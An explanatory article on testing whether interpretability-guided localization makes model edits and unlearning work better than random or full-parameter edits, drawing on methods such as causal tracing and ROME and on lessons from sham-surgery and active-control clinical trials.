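# How to test whether interpretability-guided editing beats untargeted editing

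## Locating a behaviour in a model and editing it there

Interpretability research studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs, and it can guide changes to the network. To remove an outdated fact or a dangerous skill from a language model, a researcher first looks for the parts of the network responsible for it, then edits or retrains only those parts. Researchers call this search localization. The edit's target set is the parts it may change, which can be whole layers or single weights. Localization takes computing time and skilled labour. For editing, it is worth the effort only if the edit comes out better than the same edit made to parts chosen at random or by a quick rule.

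### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, has 28 layers.

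Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the activations of the block's neurons. In one influential view, an MLP block is a kind of memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as the name of a landmark, and the second supplies what the model has stored about it.

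Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each one adds to it. If h(l) is the vector at some token position after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

This running sum is the residual stream. The model computes its prediction from the last vector in the stream, which equals the starting vector plus every attention and MLP output. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this addition to spread one edit over several layers. The addition also means that a change at one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. Layers are not freely interchangeable, since each computes its output from the sum so far, but the addition does not guarantee that a behaviour can be changed from only one place.

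A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the values the model computes from those weights for a particular text. Overwriting an activation alters a single run of the model, while changing a weight affects every later run that uses it. Most of the localization methods below examine activations, but the edits that follow mostly change weights. Using these methods to choose which weights to edit assumes that the place where information about a fact appears during a run is also a good place to rewrite the fact.

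### Four ways of localizing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model holds a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run the researcher simply records all the activations. In the noised run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so that the rest of the network no longer receives a usable subject and the right answer becomes improbable. The third run repeats the noised one with a single difference: at one token position and one layer, the researcher overwrites the activation with its value from the clean run. If that alone brings the right answer back, the restored activation carried information about the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization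 Inform Editing?*, write the measure as

tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)

where s_noise is the noised subject, r the relation ("is in the city of"), o the true answer and v the restored activation.

In their Space Needle example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one, a drop of 0.922. Suppose that restoring the activation at one position raises the probability to 0.300. The tracing effect there is 0.300 − 0.001 = 0.299, or about 32 percent of the drop. Repeating this restoration for every position and layer gives a grid of effects. In practice, researchers often restore several adjacent layers together, and Hase and colleagues use a window of ten for this prompt. A high value at layer 8 then describes the group of layers around it, so the grid can't single out one layer.

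The average effects were smaller than those in the Seattle example. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng, Bau and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The team concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

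Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, the general practice of swapping an activation from one run into another and measuring what happens to the output. Every swap costs a separate run, which becomes prohibitive when the candidates are all the neurons of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For a component whose activation is a on one prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, the estimate is

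estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the output score with respect to a)

which amounts to treating the model's response as a straight line. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts. The saving comes at the expense of accuracy, because a real swap is a large step and the response curves. The analysis in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the quadratic term that the straight line leaves out. The errors can also be very uneven: Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show a GPT-2 example in which four components carry 80 percent of the total. A target set drawn from uncorrected scores may therefore include components that exact measurement would have rejected. If an edit there does no better than an edit elsewhere,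 the fault may lie with the approximation and not with localization as such.

Probing is a way to find where in a model a piece of information can be read. The researcher collects activations from many labelled texts, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations of one layer. Repeating this for each layer or head shows where the classifier is most accurate. The method's weakness is that it leaves the model unchanged, so it can't rule out that the classifier is picking up information the model never uses. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore rates the causal strength of probing as weak and that of patching as strong, and recommends following a probe with an intervention.

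Circuit discovery looks for connections as well as components. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks and whose edges carry the output of one node into a later one. The researcher prepares a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a minimally altered prompt that breaks it. An algorithm then takes each edge in turn, replaces its signal with the value from the altered prompt, and discards the edge if the behaviour survives. The remaining edges form the circuit, a small subgraph that still produces the behaviour with everything else patched out. The best-known such algorithm, ACDC, needs a fresh run for each measurement. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces those runs with gradient estimates for all edges at once. A circuit depends on the prompts and the score used to find it, so two careful teams can get different target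 sets for what they both call the same skill.

### Locate, then update

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the common procedure "locate-then-update" in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The researcher uses an interpretability method to identify the components critical to the target behaviour, then trains only those components on the new target, keeping the rest frozen. Fact editing follows the same order but often computes the new weights directly instead of training them.

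The method that made the approach popular is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published together with causal tracing. It changes the second matrix of one MLP block. For GPT-J the default is layer 6, a choice that rests on tracing results averaged over many facts. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It feeds the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This average, the key k, stands for the subject.
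2. It searches by gradient descent for an output vector v that, if the block produced it at that token, would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty term holds the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
3. It replaces the matrix W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here C summarizes the keys that the block ordinarily receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the output wanted and the output the old matrix gave. The new matrix maps k exactly to v and disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible.

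Such an edit should change the model's answer to the original prompt, hold for rephrased questions (generalization) and leave similar subjects alone (specificity). Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to measure all three. On 7,500 of its records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100 percent of cases on the original prompt and 96.4 percent on paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100 percent on the original prompt and 87.9 percent on paraphrases, but only 40.4 percent on neighbouring subjects.

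MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, extends ROME to thousands of facts. Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all of them. It first computes the vector that the residual stream should hold at layer 8 for each new fact. It then goes up the layers in order, changing each block to supply a roughly equal share of the difference between that vector and the current one. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the questions and 89.7 percent of their paraphrases. On the original questions, fine-tuning reached 69.6 percent, and ROME, applied to one fact after another, reached 21.0 percent. ROME and MEMIT both date from 2022 and were tested on models of at most 20 billion parameters.

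Unlearning applies the same two steps to remove something from a model, such as a body of hazardous knowledge, while keeping everything else. One standard technique is gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material, usually with a second term in the objective to preserve performance on other data. Localization limits which weights this training may change. Restricted fine-tuning uses the same kind of limit to add a skill without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that often accompanies new training.

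Chen and colleagues ask whether localization might be a placebo, and they raise a difficulty for both uses. Localization is based on the model as it was before the update, but training may shift a skill from one set of components to another. If the trained model would have relied on components outside the target set, the procedure has already frozen them.

### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that the target set was good enough, but not that the location mattered, because the same edit might have succeeded elsewhere. Suppose an edit at the located layer succeeds for 95 facts in 100. If it would also succeed for 95 at any other layer, the search contributed nothing, but if it would succeed for only 40, the search contributed a great deal. ROME's lead over fine-tuning does not show that the location mattered either, since the two methods compute the change differently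 and the lead may come from the algebra of step 3.

Meng, Bau and colleagues applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18. This matched their causal tracing results, which they took as confirmation that facts are stored there. The match is better evidence than a successful edit at the traced location alone. But it compares averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in the same region even if the tracing result for a given fact doesn't predict where that fact is best edited. Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact and found that tracing effects do not predict edit success. In separate work, interventions on randomly chosen attention heads have matched interventions on located ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle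 MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing may identify the right general region and still be useless for choosing a layer within it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that finding where a run of the model carries information, as causal tracing does, is different from finding where an intervention best changes the output. A localization result can therefore be correct and still not help in choosing where to edit.

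*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining networks and towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Whether localization improves an edit matters more on that timescale, because a localization step that adds nothing takes time from more useful work.

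## What sham surgery and active-control trials teach about controls

Medical researchers have long tested whether the supposedly active part of a treatment has any effect. A patient may feel better after an operation because of what the surgeon cut or tied, but rest, physiotherapy, the hope of a cure or the passage of time could also explain the improvement. Many people have surgery when their symptoms are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway, a statistical effect known as regression to the mean. To separate these causes, investigators randomly assign patients to the real operation or to sham surgery, which leaves out only the step believed to help. *The importance of using placebo controls in nonpharmacological randomised trials* (Wartolowska, Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines a placebo control as one that resembles the treatment in every respect but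 omits the component under test.

A test of whether localization helps an edit is a test of the choice of location, so the equivalent of a sham operation is the same edit made at a random location. The targeted arm edits the target set chosen by localization, and the matched random arm edits randomly drawn target sets of the same size.

### From tied arteries to stents

In the 1950s surgeons treated angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle, by tying off the internal mammary arteries, hoping to divert blood to the heart. Cobb, Thomas and colleagues (1959), in *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic*, compared the operation with a sham in 17 patients. Six months later, according to the medical site EMCrit, both groups had less angina, took much less nitroglycerin and could exercise a little more. One severely disabled patient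 who had received the sham reported complete relief.

A year later Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, in *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*, reported on 18 patients. The surgeon tied the arteries in 13 and only exposed them in the other five, and neither the patients nor their cardiologists knew which operation had been done. All 18 felt better at once, and the relief lasted in ten of the 13 ligated patients and all five sham patients. Yet 13 of these 15 patients still had abnormal electrocardiograms during exercise. One sham patient told his doctor at six weeks that he felt much better, and died the next day after moderate exertion. Five sham patients are far too few to rule out a modest benefit from ligation, but their results show that a patient's report of relief was no evidence of one.

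The idea behind the operation may have been partly right. In *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues (2024) blocked one mammary artery with a small plug in 50 patients and gave 51 a sham procedure. Treadmill time rose by 23 seconds with the plug and 4 seconds with the sham, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.44). But a pressure-based measure of how much blood reaches the heart by side routes rose by 0.022 in the treated group and fell by 0.039 in the sham group (p < 0.0001). The planned sample was 246 patients, and in 29 of the 50 treated patients the artery was still partly open at follow-up. The groups also started from different blood-flow values, 0.120 in the treated group and 0.168 in the sham group, so regression to the mean may explain some of the gap. Even so, the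 trial illustrates how a treatment can have a real local effect but show no effect on the main outcome if the sample is small and the treatment is incompletely delivered.

A larger trial tested knee arthroscopy. Surgeons in the United States were performing more than 650,000 arthroscopic procedures a year for osteoarthritis of the knee, and in uncontrolled studies about half the patients reported less pain. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) randomized 180 patients to one of three procedures. In 61 patients, the surgeon washed out the joint (lavage). In 59, he also shaved rough cartilage and trimmed damaged tissue (débridement). In the remaining 60, he made three one-centimetre skin incisions, then asked for the instruments, moved the knee and splashed saline to simulate surgery, but put nothing into the joint.

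After two years the average pain scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 53.7 for lavage, 51.4 for débridement and 51.6 for the sham. The disguise still held at two weeks, when 13.8 percent of sham patients and 13.2 percent of the others guessed that they had received a placebo. A non-significant difference can mean that a trial was too small, so Moseley and colleagues also checked whether their confidence intervals included a benefit large enough for patients to notice, which they put at 13.5 points on the pain scale. Across all scales and follow-up times, 72 of 84 intervals excluded such a benefit. Débridement patients were slower at walking and climbing stairs than sham patients at two weeks and at one year. Sham patients received sedation and the others general anaesthesia, but it is hard to see how this mismatch could have hidden a benefit for two years.

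The results of sham-controlled trials do not always count against a procedure, as two trials of percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) show. In PCI, a cardiologist opens a narrowed heart artery from the inside, usually leaving a metal stent to hold it open. *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, from 2018, reports on 200 patients whose doctors optimized their medication for six weeks before 105 were assigned to PCI and 95 to a placebo procedure. PCI increased exercise time by 16.6 seconds more than the placebo did (95 percent confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

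That interval includes zero, but it also includes gains that a patient might value. The American College of Cardiology, in *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017), considered the trial too small for the question and asked for a larger one. Almost a quarter of the participants also had no measurable shortage of blood to the heart, according to *Angina e Ensaio ORBITA 2* (2024), so PCI had little to correct in them. *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic Coronary Syndrome/Disease* (2024) notes that PCI did reduce the shortage of blood more than the placebo did, as measured by ultrasound of the heart under stress.

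The ORBITA-2 trial, reported in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023), took patients off their angina drugs and admitted only those who then had angina and a measurable shortage of blood to the heart. It randomized 301 patients to PCI or a placebo procedure. The patients wore headphones with music and were sedated until they no longer responded to voice or touch. After 12 weeks, the average symptom score, on which lower is better, was 2.9 with PCI and 5.6 with placebo, and the odds of a better score were 2.21 times as high with PCI (95 percent interval 1.41 to 3.47). Exercise time was 59.5 seconds longer with PCI than with placebo. An earlier unblinded trial had found a 96-second gain from a cruder version of the procedure, so part of the apparent benefit of PCI probably did not come from widening the artery.

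Blinding was nearly perfect when patients left hospital but weaker at 12 weeks, when more of them guessed their group correctly than chance would predict. Some may have guessed that they had been treated because their symptoms had eased. This could have biased the symptom score somewhat, though hardly enough to explain the whole result.

ORBITA and ORBITA-2 do not contradict each other. Rajkumar and colleagues explain that ORBITA measured what PCI adds to intensive medication, while ORBITA-2 measured its effect with little or no medication. If another treatment has already produced most of the available improvement, a real effect is hard to detect. The same can happen with edits. ROME and ordinary fine-tuning both scored perfectly on the original prompt, so that measure could not have shown an advantage for either.

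### What a third arm adds

Unlike these trials, *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2018) included a group that received no procedure. It tested decompression, an operation for a common kind of shoulder pain in which surgeons remove a spur of bone and some soft tissue, on the theory that these rub against the tendons. CSAW randomly assigned 313 patients at 32 British hospitals: 106 to decompression; 103 to arthroscopy only, in which the surgeon inspected and rinsed the joint but removed nothing; and 104 to no treatment beyond a check-up. The outcome was a questionnaire score from 0 (worst) to 48 (best).

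| Arm | Average score at entry | Average score at six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompression | 25.2 | 32.7 | +7.5 |
| Arthroscopy only | 26.7 | 34.2 | +7.5 |
| No treatment | 25.5 | 29.4 | +3.9 |

A trial with only the two surgical arms would have shown that removing bone adds nothing, but not whether the shared gain of 7.5 points came from having an operation or from waiting six months. A trial of decompression against no treatment would have favoured surgery, and many readers would have credited the removal of the bone spur. Comparing all three arms shows that about half of the gain also occurred in patients who had no treatment, and that the rest accompanied either operation, whether or not bone was removed. After adjustment for differences at entry, decompression scored 1.3 points below arthroscopy only (95 percent interval −3.9 to 1.3). Decompression scored 2.8 points above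 no treatment, and arthroscopy scored 4.2 points above it.

The reason surgery did better than no treatment is less clear. Both surgical groups had one to four sessions of physiotherapy, and the third group had none. Patients in the third group also knew they were getting nothing, and disappointment may have lowered their scores. The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Beard and colleagues regard it as clinically unimportant because it falls short of their target difference of 4.5 points. But 42 percent of the arthroscopy group and 23 percent of the decompression group had not had their assigned treatment by six months. Among patients who followed their assignment, the advantages were 4.6 points for decompression and 5.3 for arthroscopy, both above the target. Those patients were no longer a random selection, though, because some people assigned to surgery recovered on the waiting list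 and cancelled. The evidence that the two operations had similar results is much stronger. This held in every analysis, and it still held after two years in a second sham-controlled trial, *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement* (2018).

A model-editing experiment can include a third arm in which training may change every weight. This arm separates the benefit of confining an edit to a small part of the network from the benefit of choosing the right part.

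### Guidance and the wider record

The main guidance on such trials is ASPIRE, which a group of surgeons, ethicists and statisticians published in 2020. Campbell, Beard and colleagues (2023) extended it after a second workshop, in *Further considerations for placebo controls in surgical trials*. They argue that the research question should decide the design, and that a placebo operation is mainly useful for testing the supposed mechanism of a new procedure or checking an established one whose benefit is in doubt. For an established procedure they favour three arms: the operation, the placebo and no treatment. If the operation and the placebo do equally well and both beat no treatment, patients are benefiting from something not yet identified. If neither beats no treatment, the case for abandoning the operation is much stronger. A trial that compared only the operation and the placebo could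 not distinguish these two cases.

Fidelity, a central term in the guidance, is how closely the placebo mimics the real procedure. High fidelity can mean spending the same time in the operating theatre, talking as though the full operation were under way and moving the instruments convincingly. This costs money and can add risk. Campbell and colleagues therefore ask how much fidelity the research question requires, and then whether the risk is proportionate. They reject compromising on a safer but less faithful sham because it would still expose patients to some risk without giving a sound answer.

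Trials have often fallen short of this. *Reporting of key methodological issues in placebo-controlled trials of surgery needs improvement* (Cousins, Blencowe and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 96 trials of invasive procedures. A third gave no reason for using a placebo, and two-thirds randomized fewer than 100 patients. Anaesthesia was the same in both groups in 67 percent of trials. Only 7 percent reported any attempt to standardize the procedures, and 4 percent reported monitoring how surgeons carried them out. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a treatment didn't work or was badly delivered.

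In placebo-controlled trials, surgery has often not proved better than a sham operation. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2016) used a strict definition of a sham, which allowed a skin incision but no change to the anatomy underneath. Ten trials with 840 patients qualified, and in eight of them the operation did not prove better than the sham. Campbell and colleagues report that more than half of placebo-controlled surgical trials showed no evidence of benefit.

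*Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (2022) points out that investigators tend to test operations of doubtful value, for conditions that often improve by themselves. Nobody runs a placebo-controlled trial of removing a malignant skin tumour, for example. These figures therefore don't mean that most operations are useless. Results for localization could be skewed in a similar way if researchers mostly test it where they already suspect that it fails.

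The 2022 analysis also suggests that the placebo response in the strict sense, a response to the experience of being treated, may be only a small part of the improvement after sham surgery. The measured benefit of surgery differed by only about 0.09 standard deviations between trials that used a placebo operation and trials that used non-surgical care. A strong placebo response should have produced a much larger gap. The trials are few and varied, and a sizeable effect remains possible for some operations. Natural recovery and other treatments given alongside the operation may account for much of what people loosely call the placebo effect. Probst and colleagues could not separate these causes in their ten trials because none had an untreated group.

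### Comparing one real treatment with another

*The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* (Swift and Huxtable, 2011) lists five kinds of control that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts: a placebo, no treatment, a different dose, an active treatment and historical records. In an active-control trial, the comparison group receives a treatment already known to work, often because withholding it would be wrong.

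The aim may be superiority, which means showing that the new treatment is better. Often it is non-inferiority, which means showing that the new treatment is not worse by more than a stated amount. A cheaper or safer treatment may be worth adopting on those terms. The amount is called the margin, M. If d is the average result of the established treatment minus that of the new one, with higher results better, then

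superiority: the whole confidence interval for d lies below 0

non-inferiority: the whole confidence interval for d lies below M

The investigators must fix M before they see the results. Under ICH E10, the international guideline on choosing control groups (2000), M cannot exceed the smallest advantage that the established treatment reliably has over a placebo. Suppose past trials show that an established drug improves a score by at least 6 points compared with placebo. If M were 8 points, a new drug could pass even if it were no better than placebo. Setting M at 3 would require the new drug to keep at least half of the established drug's benefit.

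Even with a sensible margin, a tie may mean that both treatments worked or that neither did in this trial. Telling these apart requires what ICH E10 calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Some trials lack it, and the guideline lists conditions, including depression and angina, in which drugs regarded as effective regularly fail to beat placebo. Missed doses and noisy measurements also make treatments look alike, which makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier. The safest remedy is to add a placebo arm. If the established treatment beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect, and a tie with the new treatment is evidence that both worked.

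Comparing two doses has the same ambiguity. Moseley and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which doctors rinsed arthritic knees with either 3,000 or 250 millilitres of fluid. Both groups reported better function a year later, and the original report presented this as proof that rinsing works. But the groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, so perhaps 250 millilitres is enough, or perhaps the fluid does nothing. A dose comparison is much more informative when the larger dose produces the larger effect. For an edit, the dose could be the number of weights it is allowed to change or the strength of the change.

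In brain surgery, a sham that stops short of the brain can fail to control for an important cause of improvement. In one trial of fetal cell transplants for Parkinson's disease, 11 of the 34 patients received a sham in which the surgeon drilled only partway through the skull. Swift and Huxtable recount the objection that passing an instrument into the brain causes an injury that itself seems to relieve some Parkinsonian symptoms. If so, a patient could improve because of the injury rather than the cells. To rule this out, the sham would have to injure the brain too, which adds risk for people who can't benefit from the transplant.

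Brain stimulation allows a closer control at much lower risk. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the scalp induces currents in the tissue beneath. As a control, researchers can use a coil that clicks without stimulating, or they can stimulate another site at the same strength, often the top of the head. If behaviour changes only when the intended site is stimulated, the effect depends on the site. Stimulating another site is the nearest clinical counterpart to editing a random target set, because both groups receive an active intervention and only its position differs.

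Stimulating the control site may affect the behaviour by another route or feel different to the patient. Researchers also pick the control site because they expect it to be irrelevant, and comparing the target site with only that one can make the target look special when many other sites would have worked just as well. Drawing target sets at random avoids this problem because they can include useful sites as well as useless ones.

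### How far the analogy goes

Model editing has no equivalent of a patient's placebo response, because a network has no expectations about its treatment. A sham edit therefore doesn't need to imitate the experience of treatment, as splashed saline and music in headphones do for patients. A sham control is still useful, because an edit can improve a model's scores in several ways that don't depend on finding the right location.

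Limiting an edit to a small number of weights leaves less room to disturb the rest of the network, so it may preserve old abilities better wherever those weights lie. If the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, damage almost anywhere in the network may lower the model's score on questions about it, much as injury to the brain may relieve a tremor. A research team may also spend weeks adjusting the training settings for its localized edit but run the comparison edit once with default settings. The extra tuning then resembles the physiotherapy in CSAW, which both surgical groups received but the untreated group did not. In a comparison with an unedited model, or with carelessly run fine-tuning, all of these effects would look like benefits of localization.

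The experimenter's expectations can also bias experiments on networks, as they can trials on patients. Wartolowska and colleagues warn that people who deliver a treatment can't always be blind to it and that their hopes and loyalties may bias the result. A researcher who knows which arm is targeted may stop its training when the results look good or rerun it after a poor result, but accept a poor result from a random arm because they expected it.

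A tie, however, means something different for edits than for operations. When arthroscopy does no better than a sham, there is little reason to keep performing it. A random edit is still a complete edit and may work very well, so if it matches the targeted one, a researcher can keep editing and drop the search. Surgeons face a harder choice when a placebo operation helps patients, because someone must decide whether to offer an operation that works for unknown reasons. The tie must still come from an experiment with assay sensitivity, meaning one that would have detected a difference if there were one. If both arms score 100 percent, or if both fail, the result provides little evidence about location. Only a case in which location is known to matter can establish assay sensitivity. Whether a simple rule could replace localization is a non-inferiority question, so the researcher needs a margin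 for what counts as good enough.

The analogy is also imperfect because a random edit may not leave out the critical step. In sham surgery, the surgeon can usually be sure that step was omitted, since no one removed any bone. A random target set may include some of the components that localization would have chosen, and editing other components may still affect those through the residual stream. The matched random arm therefore measures how well an edit works at an ordinary location, not how well it works without any contribution from the located components.

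Most of the ethical limits on sham surgery don't apply to model editing. Sham operations carry real risk. In the trials that Probst and colleagues reviewed, there were 0.14 serious adverse events per patient after sham surgery and 0.22 after the real operation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Investigators therefore keep sham groups small and seldom use more than one kind. A researcher editing a model can test the targeted edit and a hundred random ones on the same fact, each in a fresh copy of the same model, so that no edit affects the next. This is impossible with patients, whose operations are often irreversible. The hundred results also show how much outcomes vary with the location of the edit, so the researcher can see whether the targeted edit stands out from the random ones or only beats one that happened to do badly. The main limit is the amount of computing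 required.

Ten thousand facts edited in GPT-J all share one set of weights and one training history, so in some respects they resemble ten thousand measurements on a single patient. They can show precisely whether location matters in GPT-J, but they may not show whether it matters in another model.

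## Choosing the comparison arms

The arms that an experiment needs depend on the claim under test, and discussions of localized editing easily run five claims together:

- The located part carries information about the fact or behaviour.
- Editing the located part has the intended effect.
- Editing there works better than editing elsewhere.
- The located part is the best place to edit.
- The localization method chooses better places than a cheap rule does.

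A successful edit supports only the claim that editing that part of the model works. Causal tracing or a probe can support the separate claim that the part carries information, and neither requires an edit. Hase and colleagues list many papers that checked a localization by editing the located part. In their tests on GPT-J, ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last, so almost any layer would have passed this check.

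An edit guided by interpretability can succeed yet do little or no better than an edit made elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B and selected the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Optimizing an edit confined to those heads made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as tuning all the heads did. But the same procedure often worked just as well on 16 heads chosen at random. They also sampled 24 single heads at random. For five of these, editing that head alone matched tuning all the heads, although none of the five had high probing accuracy. The heads selected by probing had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions but none on answers that the model wrote itself.

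### The value of a target set

Comparing places requires a score for each one. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, define one for unlearning that also suits other edits. Let S be a target set, and let θ(S) be the model that results from running a fixed edit procedure with everything outside S frozen. The value of S is

V(S) = J(θ(S)), where J = gain on the target − collateral damage

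Both terms compare the edited model with the unedited one, so an empty target set has a value of zero. Qian and colleagues keep the training objective, the optimizer, the order of the examples, the limit on editable weights and the evaluation the same for every S. Otherwise a difference in V could come from something other than the location of the edit.

For a given edit procedure, the best target set is the one with the highest V among all sets within the size limit, but it may not be the best for another procedure. Qian and colleagues used one scoring method to choose equally large sets for two different unlearning objectives, and only about 14 percent of the sets' combined members were in both, so a fact may have no single best place to edit.

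Now let T be the targeted arm's set, F the set of all weights, and R₁ to Rₖ the random sets, with average value V̄(R). Adding and subtracting V̄(R) gives

V(T) − V(F) = [V̄(R) − V(F)] + [V(T) − V̄(R)]

or, in words,

targeted − full-parameter = restriction effect + placement effect

The restriction effect is what an edit gains or loses from being limited to fewer weights. The placement effect is what it gains or loses because localization chose those weights. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any outcome, including a single accuracy score. What the placement effect includes depends on how closely the random sets match the targeted one. If they match only in size, it includes any benefit from choosing MLP blocks over attention heads.

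Two groups have run all three arms. Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn either hazardous biology or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. For these tasks, the score in the table is the share of target questions the model now gets wrong plus its accuracy on a general question-answering test. The unedited model's scores would be the same in every arm, so they cancel out of the differences. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. They let 30 percent of the model change, chosen either at random or by IBCircuit, a circuit-discovery method. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Positive effects in the table are improvements.

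| Task and outcome | Full-parameter | Matched random | Targeted | Restriction effect | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning biology, combined score | 1.152 | 1.157 | 1.193 | +0.005 | +0.036 |
| Unlearning induction, combined score | 1.197 | 1.311 | 1.322 | +0.114 | +0.011 |
| BoolQ fine-tuning, accuracy | 0.677 | 0.667 | 0.697 | −0.010 | +0.030 |
| BoolQ fine-tuning, perplexity | 14.2 | 11.7 | 12.1 | +2.5 | −0.4 |

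The targeted arm beat the full-parameter arm in both unlearning tasks, by 0.041 for biology and 0.125 for induction. The induction result is weaker evidence for localization, despite the larger advantage, because random sets produced 0.114 of the 0.125. Chen and colleagues suggest that biological knowledge sits mostly in MLP blocks, which keep their roles during training, while a skill such as induction depends on attention heads, whose roles shift. However, the biology advantage is small and depends on how one weighs forgetting against general performance, because the targeted arm forgot more than the full-parameter arm but scored slightly lower on the general test (0.457 against 0.467 accuracy).

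The placement effect on BoolQ accuracy is a difference of nine out of 300 test questions, from one training run with one random set. It did not hold up when Seth and colleagues compared 16 combinations of selection method and model, where circuit-based sets scored on average 0.001 below random ones. The perplexity result is clearer. Training every weight raised perplexity from 11.05 to 14.2, and in other groups of runs to about 21 or 22, while with random sets it stayed between 11.7 and 13.9. Freezing 70 percent of the model protected its general ability regardless of which 70 percent was frozen.

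### Seven arms and what each one excludes

The targeted arm needs company, and seven comparisons are available. Each can exclude a different rival explanation of the targeted arm's result.

| Arm | Rival explanation it can exclude | Cost for each fact or task | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | The edit achieved nothing | Evaluation only | An edit almost anywhere may beat it |
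| Full-parameter | Ordinary training would do as well | One run, with the most memory | Settings that suit a small set may damage the whole model |
| Matched random | Any set of this size would do | One edit for every random set | A single draw may be lucky or unlucky |
| Simple-rule | A fixed choice would do as well | One edit | The researcher may have picked the rule after seeing results |
| Swapped-target | The located parts suit any edit | One edit, usually with no new localization | Sets for different facts may overlap heavily |
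| Lowest-ranked parts | The ranking has no bearing on the edit | One edit | The bottom of the ranking may be unusually bad |
| Best set found by search | A much better place exists | Dozens of edits or more | The search may cover too few sets, or fit its own test facts |

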